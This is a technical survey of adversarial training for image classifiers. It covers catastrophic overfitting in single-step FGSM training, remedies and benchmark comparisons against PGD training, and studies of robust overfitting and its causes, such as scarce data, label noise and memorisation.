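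Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, often within one epoch. Meanwhile, accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy, so the training loss does not reveal the problem. Unlike robust overfitting, which is slower and affects only new images, catastrophic overfitting also destroys robustness on the training images.

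A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't reliably prevent it. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran Wong and colleagues' method on several networks at a radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.48% with PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, and 0.00% with a wide network. With ResNet-18, it averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20 points, because only some runs collapsed. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.00% with three of the four networks.

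Teymourian and colleagues tried free training on twelve combinations of network and dataset, and it did not collapse in any of them. But it was roughly 3 to 4 points less robust than ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### When the loss bends

A single-step attack relies on the loss being close to linear within the perturbation set. Teymourian and colleagues showed that this assumption fails badly after a collapse. They attacked an FGSM-trained network with single steps of different sizes, and its accuracy was 38.17% at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. PGD reduced it to below 0.2% at all three radii. A longer step could do less harm than a shorter one because the loss rose and then fell along the step. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network resists particular step sizes and not the whole perturbation set.

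One way to measure the bending is to compare the direction of the gradient at two nearby points. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. GradAlign, a method from 2020, adds a penalty to the loss when the gradient at an image differs in direction from the gradient at a random point nearby. A later method, ELLE, also penalises departures from local linearity. Computing these penalties can take up much of the time that a single-step attack saves. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 80% as long as multi-step PGD training.

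Teymourian and colleagues found a warning signal, PertAlign, that takes less compute. It compares the input gradient from the attack with the one from the weight update that follows, so it needs no extra passes. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD.

An attack step that overshoots a peak in the loss can produce an abnormal adversarial example, an attacked image with a lower loss than the original. Training on it doesn't lower the peak between the two images and may make the loss more curved. The AAER method penalises these examples. But in the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, abnormal examples became more common only after accuracy under FGSM and PGD had diverged. This suggests that they worsen a collapse already under way more than they start it.

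Neither penalty works on every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues tried both on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. AutoAttack accuracy was 1.89% with AAER and 0.77% with GradAlign. They then tried five strengths of the GradAlign penalty, and the best gave only 8.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD, a weaker attack.

### Perturbations that give away the label

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some of the training images. The network then behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that FGSM perturbations can act as weak triggers. One pathway in the network learns to read the label from the perturbation, while another continues to classify clean images.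 This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016.

Their best evidence comes from an intervention in which they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that favored perturbations that differed from their class's average. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10 without this term and 33.99% with it. The improvement was smaller under stronger attacks, with accuracy reaching 21.00% under 50-step PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack.

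This result fits the trigger explanation but doesn't rule out others. The added term also makes the perturbations more varied, which should help if the real problem is that FGSM keeps producing similar ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart in a healthy network but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. They take the overlap as a sign that the separate pathway dominates the gradient. This finding is harder to interpret, because one might expect perturbations that reveal the label to become easier to tell apart, though a weak trigger could be hidden in a small part of the pattern.

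The backdoor comparison also suggested remedies. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped only briefly before the collapse returned. Zhao and colleagues also penalised weights far from their layer's average, to stop the separate pathway from forming, and report that this made training stable.

### Weights that drift without raising the loss

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the run, saving the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the current weights' clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while their accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

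The FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, so the loss became more curved first. Even a short multi-step attack could fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

Pan next tested points along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, rerunning the training attack at each point. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along these lines, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Gradient descent therefore has almost no slope to follow back to the robust weights. On this account, random noise in the updates moves the weights away from the robust ones, and averaging cancels much of that noise. This explains well why a collapsed network doesn't recover, but it is less clear why the weights start to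 drift when they do.

The proposed fix is to replace the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best value. In runs that did not collapse, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6. One run ended with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack when the threshold was 8 points, but only 7.94% when it was 10, because the reset came an epoch later and the average had already started to degrade.

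Although Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training, the fix doesn't work there because the average eventually drifts too. It does work with a more elaborate single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs of this method collapsed without resets, while none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

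Only one of those four runs triggered a reset, so there is little direct evidence that resets rescue a run. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and that in one failed run validation accuracy stayed high while test robustness disappeared.

These explanations mostly describe different parts of the same event. The loss can become curved around each image because the network has learned to use the perturbation as a clue, and the weights can drift towards such a solution because the training loss hardly changes as they do.

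### The newest methods against PGD training

Some recent work changes the loss and leaves the attack alone. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the cross-entropy on the attacked image with

L(f(x)) + d · ∇f L(f(x)) + ¼ ‖d‖², where d = f(x + δ) − f(x)

Here f gives the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities, and d is the change in those scores under attack. The expression is an upper bound on the cross-entropy at x + δ, because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is at most ½. Minimizing it encourages the network to classify the clean image correctly and keep its scores stable under attack. You and Lee report that it makes several single-step methods more robust for little extra training time. But the bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found, so a weak attack can still miss the worst one.

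Pan and Yao's benchmark gives the broadest comparison of cheap methods with PGD training. They trained every method for 100 epochs at a radius of 8/255, with no extra data. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy, along with Pan's reset method, which followed the same protocol. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training method | Seconds on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
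|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 1,996 | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 1,902 | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| NuAT | 2,937 | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's reset method | about 3,800 | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
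| PGD | 6,954 | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD, weight averaging | 7,027 | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The single-step methods all used weight averaging, and their large leads are over the PGD run without it. The best ones are roughly level with PGD when it also uses weight averaging. LIET, which removes label information during training, is half a point behind on CIFAR-10 and takes 37% as long. The reset method is level on CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead on the other two datasets, in about half the time. Pan helped develop both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful.

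Other methods have drawbacks that don't show up in the CIFAR-10 column. NuAT, which penalises changes in the outputs of a whole batch at once, does well on CIFAR-10 but fails on the harder datasets. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved earlier in training, and on Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.57 GB of graphics memory, four times as much as PGD.

The benchmark fixes the number of epochs rather than the compute, so it doesn't test whether PGD training with fewer steps or epochs would do as well in the same time. Teymourian and colleagues come closer to an equal-compute test by including two-step PGD. It makes three forward and three backward passes per batch, while most single-step methods make two of each.

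The SORA method adjusts the attack's step size to the shape of the loss. It estimates a number v, which measures how much of the slope at the starting point remains where the step lands and equals 1 if the loss is linear. The maximum step is 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε. At ε = 8/255 the cap is about 0.063, and it applies whenever v is above 0.68. If v falls to 0.5, the maximum drops to 0.04, or about 10/255. Each pixel value gets its own random step between zero and the maximum.

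SORA takes v from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes. It doesn't clip the result to the usual radius, and during training a pixel value can move by as much as 3ε. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for PreActResNet-18, under the usual limit:

| Dataset | SORA | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.83% | 42.30% | 46.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.56% | 20.72% | 22.88% |
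| TissueMNIST | 47.06% | 46.75% | 48.56% |
| PathMNIST | 35.54% | 40.84% | 50.70% |

SORA is slightly more robust than two-step PGD on the first three datasets and uses a third fewer passes. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy is 3.9 points lower, so part of its gain in robustness may come from giving up clean accuracy. Ten-step PGD is ahead in robustness on all four datasets, and by 15 points on PathMNIST.

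On CIFAR-10, SORA's maximum step stayed at its cap for nearly the whole run, so the adaptation had almost no effect. SORA was no more robust there than N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise than Wong and colleagues' method and leaves out the clipping. On PathMNIST the adaptation mattered, and N-FGSM reached only 1.90%. Teymourian and colleagues stress that SORA uses the same settings everywhere, but they chose two of those settings on PathMNIST. Raising the 0.02 in the formula to 0.05 cut accuracy under PGD-10 there from 45.56% to 19.90%.

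### Larger radii

With a larger radius, the loss can curve more over a single attack step. Teymourian and colleagues trained four single-step methods on CIFAR-10 at radii of up to 16/255. At 12/255, SORA and N-FGSM were about equally robust (37.32% and 37.54% under PGD-10), and SORA had 2.8 points more clean accuracy. At 16/255, N-FGSM was more robust (29.23% against 27.12%), but SORA had higher clean accuracy (67.66% against 61.20%). MultiGrad, which combines gradients from several random starts, did nearly as well as both at 12/255, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.00% at 16/255.

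This experiment included no PGD-trained networks, so it doesn't show how much robustness single-step training gives up at these radii. Teymourian and colleagues give a hint in a separate test, where they attacked the networks from their main CIFAR-10 comparison at several radii. The network trained with ten-step PGD led SORA by 2.0 points at 9/255 (45.94% to 43.97%) and by 2.8 points at 17/255 (16.96% to 14.17%). Relative to the PGD network's accuracy, the lead grew from about 4% to about 16%.

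Tuning can also cancel the compute saved by a single-step method. Ten-step PGD makes 5.5 times as many passes per batch as a typical single-step method, so trying six settings of the single-step method takes more compute than one PGD run of the same length. With two-step PGD, trying just two settings takes more compute than the PGD run.

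## What is robust overfitting, and how large is it?

Robust overfitting is a gradual fall in robust accuracy on new images late in training, while robust accuracy on the training images still rises. Rice and colleagues named it in 2020, after repeating Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracking the test error under attack throughout the run. It remains a problem, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists it as a central failure mode of adversarial training.

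### The learning curve

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust test error fell to its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut. It then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, which amounts to about 820 more errors on the 10,000 attacked test images. Robust error on the training images kept falling during this rise.

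Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, so someone who tracked only training loss and clean accuracy would not have noticed the robust overfitting.

The team's code repository, *robust overfitting*, has logs that show the same pattern epoch by epoch. In one run, they trained a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate once, after 60:

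| Epochs completed | Robust training error | Robust test error | Robust test loss | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54.0% | 52.8% | 1.407 | 26.6% |
| 61 | 47.7% | 48.3% | 1.268 | 20.2% |
| 65 | 43.7% | 47.4% | 1.249 | 18.9% |
| 85 | 39.3% | 49.3% | 1.333 | 17.9% |
| 110 | 36.1% | 51.9% | 1.505 | 16.7% |

A single epoch at the lower learning rate improved every column. (The training error is averaged over the epoch while the weights are still changing, so it can be higher than the test error.) Robust test error reached its minimum after 65 epochs. Over the next 45 epochs it rose by 4.5 points, while robust training error fell by 7.5 points.

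Robust test loss ended higher than before the cut, even though the network made slightly fewer mistakes. The most likely reason is that the network had become more confident in its wrong answers.

The network was also far from fitting the attacked training images. It misclassified 44% of them when the decline began and 36% at the end.

### How much robustness is lost on each dataset

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on four datasets, under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 limit. In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint and "final" is the average over the last five epochs. The clean errors come from the same points in training:

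| Dataset | Limit | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Clean error, best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% to 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% to 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% to 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% to 45.9% |
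| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% to 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% to 63.2% |

Robust error rose in all eight cases, but by very different amounts. On every dataset except ImageNet, it rose more under the ℓ∞ limit, which is the stronger threat at these radii. The comparison is most reliable on SVHN and CIFAR-100, where both runs used PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ run used the wide network, so some of the difference may come from the architecture.

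Robust overfitting removed a larger share of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the drop in percentage points was smaller. Under the ℓ∞ limit, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, a loss of about a quarter, and from 56.8% to 48.6% on CIFAR-10, a loss of about a seventh.

The smallest rise, 1.2 points on SVHN, may be partly noise. The "best" error is the lowest of many noisy measurements on the test set, which makes it slightly too low, and in the team's CIFAR-10 logs robust test error often changes by about a point from one epoch to the next. That noise is too small to explain rises of 6 to 8 points.

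The measured size of robust overfitting also depends on the attack. All these figures come from PGD with ten steps or fewer. Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained network lost far less robust accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD than under plain PGD.

### Why the ImageNet figures need separate treatment

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues kept training two robust ResNet-50 checkpoints that another group had released, eventually at a learning rate of 0.001. Further training first lowered the ℓ∞ checkpoint's robust error from 66.4% to 62.7%, then made it much worse. The ℓ2 checkpoint's robust error changed little until they cut the learning rate, after which it rose too.

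These runs show that training past the released checkpoints can destroy most of their robustness. They are weaker evidence that robust overfitting is three or four times as severe on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, because something besides the usual robust overfitting may have gone wrong. Clean error also rose, by 13.5 and 23.1 points, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell. The ℓ∞ results were also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points in robust error and 14.3 in clean error over the last five epochs.

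The ℓ2 radius that Rice and colleagues used for ImageNet is 3, although their main table gives 76/255 and their text gives 128/255. The published conference version repeats both values. Their appendix describes an attack with a radius of 3, and the log folder in their repository is labelled with the same number. MadryLab's *robustness*, the software library that includes the released checkpoints, also lists the ℓ2 network as trained at a radius of 3. It gives a robust error of about 65% at that radius and 46% at 0.5, which is almost exactly 128/255. A best error of 63.0% after further training therefore fits a radius of 3 and neither of the smaller values. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 3 allows the attacker to change every value by about 2 levels.

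### Other training methods

The decline occurs with TRADES as well as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, robust error with TRADES rose from 45.0% to 50.6% under the ℓ∞ limit. Rice and colleagues tried TRADES with two networks and two schedules, and robust accuracy clearly declined in three of the four combinations. The exception was the smaller network on TRADES's own schedule, which ends after 100 epochs, only 25 epochs after the first learning rate cut. They suggest that the run was too short and the network too small for the decline to appear.

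Robust error also rose during FGSM training with a random start, from 53.7% to 59.8%. This run used an attack step of 7/255 instead of 10/255 because the longer step led to catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) associates robust overfitting with multi-step training and catastrophic overfitting with single-step training, but the FGSM results show that single-step training can suffer from either.

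### Changing the learning rate schedule

Because the decline on CIFAR-10 began soon after the first learning rate cut, Rice and colleagues tested whether a gentler schedule would prevent it. They trained PreActResNet-18 with four alternatives to the sudden cut:

- nine small reductions spread over 500 epochs
- a straight-line decrease from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to 0 over 200 epochs
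- a cyclic schedule that rises to 0.2 and then falls back to 0 over 200 epochs

All four schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred and the best checkpoint was worse than with the sudden cut in learning rate. The cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of the run, and stretching it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse. A short cyclic run can avoid the decline, but only if the number of epochs is right, since a longer run brings the decline back. With FGSM training, a 50-epoch cyclic run ended at a robust error of 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run.

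They also varied the timing and size of the sudden cut in the learning rate. Cutting it after 60 to 90 epochs gave best errors of 46.9% to 47.4%, compared with 46.7% for a cut after 100. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best error to 46.0%, while cutting it only to 0.05 raised the best error to 49.3%. In these runs too, the error rose again after reaching its lowest point.

The logs of two of these runs help separate the effect of the learning rate from that of training time. Both runs lasted 110 epochs, but one cut the rate after 60 epochs and the other after 90. Over the last five epochs, robust test error averaged 50.8% with the early cut and 48.2% with the late one. The second run's robust test error stayed roughly level between epochs 60 and 90, while its learning rate was still high. The number of epochs at a low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than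 the total number. The SVHN runs fit this account, since Rice and colleagues started them at a low rate of 0.01 and robust error began to rise before any cut, after only nine epochs under the ℓ2 limit.

### Larger networks and double descent

Wider networks are more robust, but they decline as well. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks with width factors from 1 to 20, where the factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer. Robust error rose late in training at every width. The two largest networks for which they give exact figures are:

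| Width factor | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 |

Doubling the network's width lowered its final error by 2.6 points, but the narrower network's error had risen by more than three times that amount late in training. So the wider network ended training less robust than the narrower one had been at its best.

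As width increased, the robust test error of the final networks fell, rose, and then fell again beyond a width factor of about 5, a pattern called double descent. This may seem to conflict with robust overfitting, because training for longer can also be seen as making a model more complex.

Double descent in model size is compatible with robust overfitting because it compares different networks, each trained to the end, while robust overfitting compares one network at different times in training. In the table, robust error falls from the first row to the second, as the network gets larger, and rises from the "best" column to the "final" one, as training continues. Evidence that a larger network helps is therefore no reason to expect that longer training will help.

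Adversarial training also differs from the usual account of double descent in where the second fall in test error began. It began at a width where the networks still made many mistakes on attacked training images, well below the width needed to fit them all.

### How the effect depends on the radius

Adversarial training with a radius of zero is ordinary training, which usually shows no such decline, so one would expect robust overfitting to grow with the radius. It does, up to 8/255. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) plots CIFAR-10 learning curves for ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. The decline is mild at 2/255 and becomes more severe as the radius increases.

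Beyond 8/255, the number of points lost goes down again:

| Radius | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Fall | Fall as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that very large radii reduce robust overfitting. They argue that networks trained at these radii learn fewer cross-class features early on, such as wheels, which cars and trucks share, and so have fewer to lose later. But the last column shows that the networks lose about the same share of their best robust accuracy at all three radii. Much of the apparent improvement may come from the lower best robust accuracy at large radii, which makes the same proportional loss smaller in absolute terms.

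### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and there is less for vision transformers. Wei and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of a small transformer, DeiT-Ti, on CIFAR-10. The last checkpoint relied less on cross-class features than the best one, as in their convolutional networks. This suggests that the transformer changed in a similar way, but the comparison covers only features and doesn't measure how much robustness the transformer lost, if any.

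*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) evaluates the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under FGSM to prevent robust overfitting. This choice doesn't show how much robustness the last checkpoint would have lost.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a simplified transformer can fit its adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still have almost no robust error on new data, which makes the overfitting harmless, or "benign". The proof requires a sufficiently clear signal in the data and a moderate perturbation radius, so it doesn't rule out robust overfitting in transformers trained on real photographs.

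### Prompt tuning of vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs, classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the fixed words around the class name with adjustable numbers, and adversarial prompt tuning trains those numbers on attacked images. This takes far less compute than adversarially training the whole model.

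Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found a different kind of decline in this setting when they tuned prompts on some of a dataset's classes and tested them on all of them. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, robust test loss stayed stable for the classes seen in training but rose steadily for the unseen ones. The gap between robust and clean loss widened only for the unseen classes.

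The effect on accuracy was large. Across 11 datasets at a radius of 4/255, a standard method of adversarial prompt tuning averaged 27.40% robust accuracy on the classes it trained on, well above the 14.62% for TeCoA, a version of CLIP made robust by fine-tuning and tested without prompt tuning. On unseen classes, prompt tuning averaged 10.96%, below TeCoA's 16.14%.

Chen and colleagues call this "robust generalization overfitting" and distinguish it from robust overfitting, in which the network gets worse on new images of the classes it trained on. Their tuned prompts did not get worse on such images. They attribute the problem to shortcuts, features that help against attacks on the seen classes but do not carry over to others. Their method for steering the prompt away from these shortcuts raised robust accuracy on unseen classes to 15.65%, and robust accuracy on seen classes was 27.48%.

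## Do scarce data and memorised labels cause robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting might result from having too few training images, since an attacker can exploit the errors that a small sample leaves in a network's weights. Other possible causes are the labels of the attacked images, or particular images that the network memorises late in training. Some of these explanations are compatible, but others predict different results.

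### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared ordinary and robust learning in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. It has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ* + σz

Here θ* is a fixed vector of length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and z is standard normal noise. The noise level σ may be as high as a constant times d^(1/4). At that level, a single entry of the input gives almost no information about the class, so a classifier has to combine many entries.

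A natural method averages yx over n examples and uses the result, w, as the weights of a linear classifier. One example is enough to bring the ordinary error below 1%, however large d is. Most of each weight is then noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier sums the entries.

The noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack, because an attacker can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n examples, the noise in each weight is about σ/√n, which adds about εdσ/√n to that reduction, while the average margin is about d. The classifier therefore needs n to be well above ε²σ², which at the highest noise level is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method does much better, because the robust error of any learning algorithm stays close to 50% with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples. The value of √d is seven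 times as large for 224 by 224 photographs as for CIFAR-10 images.

This helps explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images. It doesn't explain why robust test accuracy falls during training, because the bound depends on the number of examples, not training time. In the 110-epoch run that Rice and colleagues logged, scarce data could explain a gap that widened because robust training error fell, but not why robust test error rose by 4.5 points.

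A more general result has the same limitation. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies smooth predictors trained on noisy labels with squared loss. Robust test error is at least v, the variance of the label noise. Robust training error is at most (√R + Lρ)², where R is the clean training error, L is the steepest slope of the predictor and ρ is the attack radius. The gap is therefore at least v − (√R + Lρ)². This bound grows as R falls, but only because the training term shrinks, while the lower bound on test error stays at v. Scarce data may make robust overfitting possible, and extra data may reduce it, but something in the later weight updates must make the network worse.

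### Memorising one-hot labels

A one-hot label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so training on it keeps pushing the network's confidence up. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong target for some attacked images. If an image lies near the boundary between two classes, a good classifier should be unsure about its worst-case version. In their account, the network first learns the easier images, then memorises the one-hot labels of the hard ones and becomes less robust on new images.

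The team first tested whether a network can memorise attacked images by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy, while PGD training failed to converge. Both methods used the same network, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure. The difference seems to come from the loss, since TRADES includes a term for unaltered images and the network fitted those first. When the team added a similar term to PGD training and gradually phased it out, PGD training memorised the random labels too.

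Two observations support the link to robust overfitting. The decline did not occur at small radii, where a confident label is more appropriate. The same images were also hard for two separately trained networks. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two difficulty rankings was 0.85 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones), so the rankings put a pair of images in the same order about 92% of the time.

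Their main test used temporal ensembling to discourage the network from suddenly becoming certain. This method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it cut the fall in accuracy under PGD-10 from 7.72 points to 0.96. Label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and shares it equally among the others, cut the fall only to 4.80 points. Softer labels therefore seem to help more when they depend on the image.

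The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Agreement between networks shows that some images are hard, but not that their labels are unsuitable. Temporal ensembling constrains the network on every image, not just the hard ones, so its success is consistent with any explanation in which rising confidence causes robust overfitting.

### When the attack makes the label wrong

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, claim more specifically that the attack itself creates wrong labels. Suppose an attack makes 100 similar pictures of horses so ambiguous that "horse" would be the right label for only 90 of them. Adversarial training still labels all 100 as horses, so ten labels are wrong, even though every original label was right.

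They derived a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

share ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(m/L) − (ε²/4)M − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

Here q is the average probability of the correct label for an unaltered image, N is the number of images, L is the steepest slope of that probability as the image changes, and m and M are its smallest and largest curvatures. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.006. As long as the first term dominates, the bound rises with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. But the bound requires the probability to curve by at least m in every direction, which is a strong assumption for images with thousands of pixel values. It also can't be calculated for a real dataset without estimates of m, M and L.

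In the most informative experiment, Dong, Liu and Shang kept the adversarial examples fixed instead of regenerating them as the network trained. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an already robust network, and then trained a new network on the results with standard training. At a perturbation radius of 16/255, test error fell and then clearly rose. It didn't rise when they trained on the original images or on images with added Gaussian noise, even when the noise was strong enough to make the test error similar.

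A fixed set of attacked images is therefore enough to cause overfitting, even without an attacker that adapts to the network. The experiment gives less clear evidence about wrong labels, partly because it used twice the usual radius and a tenth of the training data. Unlike random noise, adversarial changes also contain patterns that point a network towards another class, and a network might learn those patterns from an image that people would still call a horse. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues shows that people do see some attacked images as a different class, but those images were made by attacking an exceptionally robust network.

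Wrong labels might harm robustness in particular. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained networks on data with deliberately wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under PGD rose sharply, while error on unaltered test images rose much more slowly. This resembles robust overfitting, where clean accuracy often holds steady or improves while robust accuracy falls.

If wrong labels are the cause, better labels should stop the decline. Dong, Liu and Shang mixed the one-hot labels with the predictions of a network they had already trained adversarially. With a fixed mixture, the fall in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 5.93 points to 2.43. When they tuned the mixture to match the labels of held-out attacked images, the fall shrank to 0.25 points. This is good evidence that label quality matters, although the tuned labels also limit the network's confidence,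 as temporal ensembling does.

### Does robustness come back after 1,000 epochs?

In ordinary training with many wrong labels, double descent can also occur over epochs, so that test error falls a second time late in a long run. Rice and colleagues regarded robust overfitting as separate from double descent. But if adversarial training creates wrong labels, its test error should eventually fall a second time too.

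Dong, Liu and Shang looked for a second fall in robust test error by training wide residual networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 for far longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate. In a network with a width factor of 5, the error fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose without falling again, and in a small network it fell throughout. Ordinary training with wrong labels shows the same dependence on network size.

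The result supports the view that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent, at least for that network and learning rate. It doesn't show that a normal run, with its learning-rate cuts, would recover if it ran longer. Training for that long is also impractical, since 1,000 epochs with a ten-step attack take about as much compute as 7,700 ordinary epochs.

### Are easy or hard images to blame?

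Two studies removed images from training to find out which ones cause the decline, and reached opposite conclusions.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to training images with a low loss. They found that most attacked training images have a low loss at small radii, where robust overfitting doesn't occur, while losses vary widely at large radii. They then trained PreActResNet-18 at a radius of 8/255, leaving out images whose loss fell in a chosen range. Leaving out low-loss images from the start prevented robust overfitting, but leaving out high-loss images from epoch 100 did not. They argue that as the network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak to make low-loss images useful, and training on them does harm.

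In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) attribute robust overfitting to hard training images. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty, measured as average loss over a whole training run. The hardest images were often unusual or ambiguous, and some had the wrong label. They then trained ResNet-18 separately on the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random images and the 10,000 hardest. Robust test error rose late in training with the random images but not with the easiest. With the hardest images, the network fit the training set but did little better than chance on test images, even after 600 epochs or with a different optimiser.

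The same pattern appeared in training on all 50,000 images. The loss on the easiest tenth fell first. Late in training, the loss on the harder groups fell fastest, while robust test error was rising. But adding the hard images to the easier ones still improved the network if training stopped early enough.

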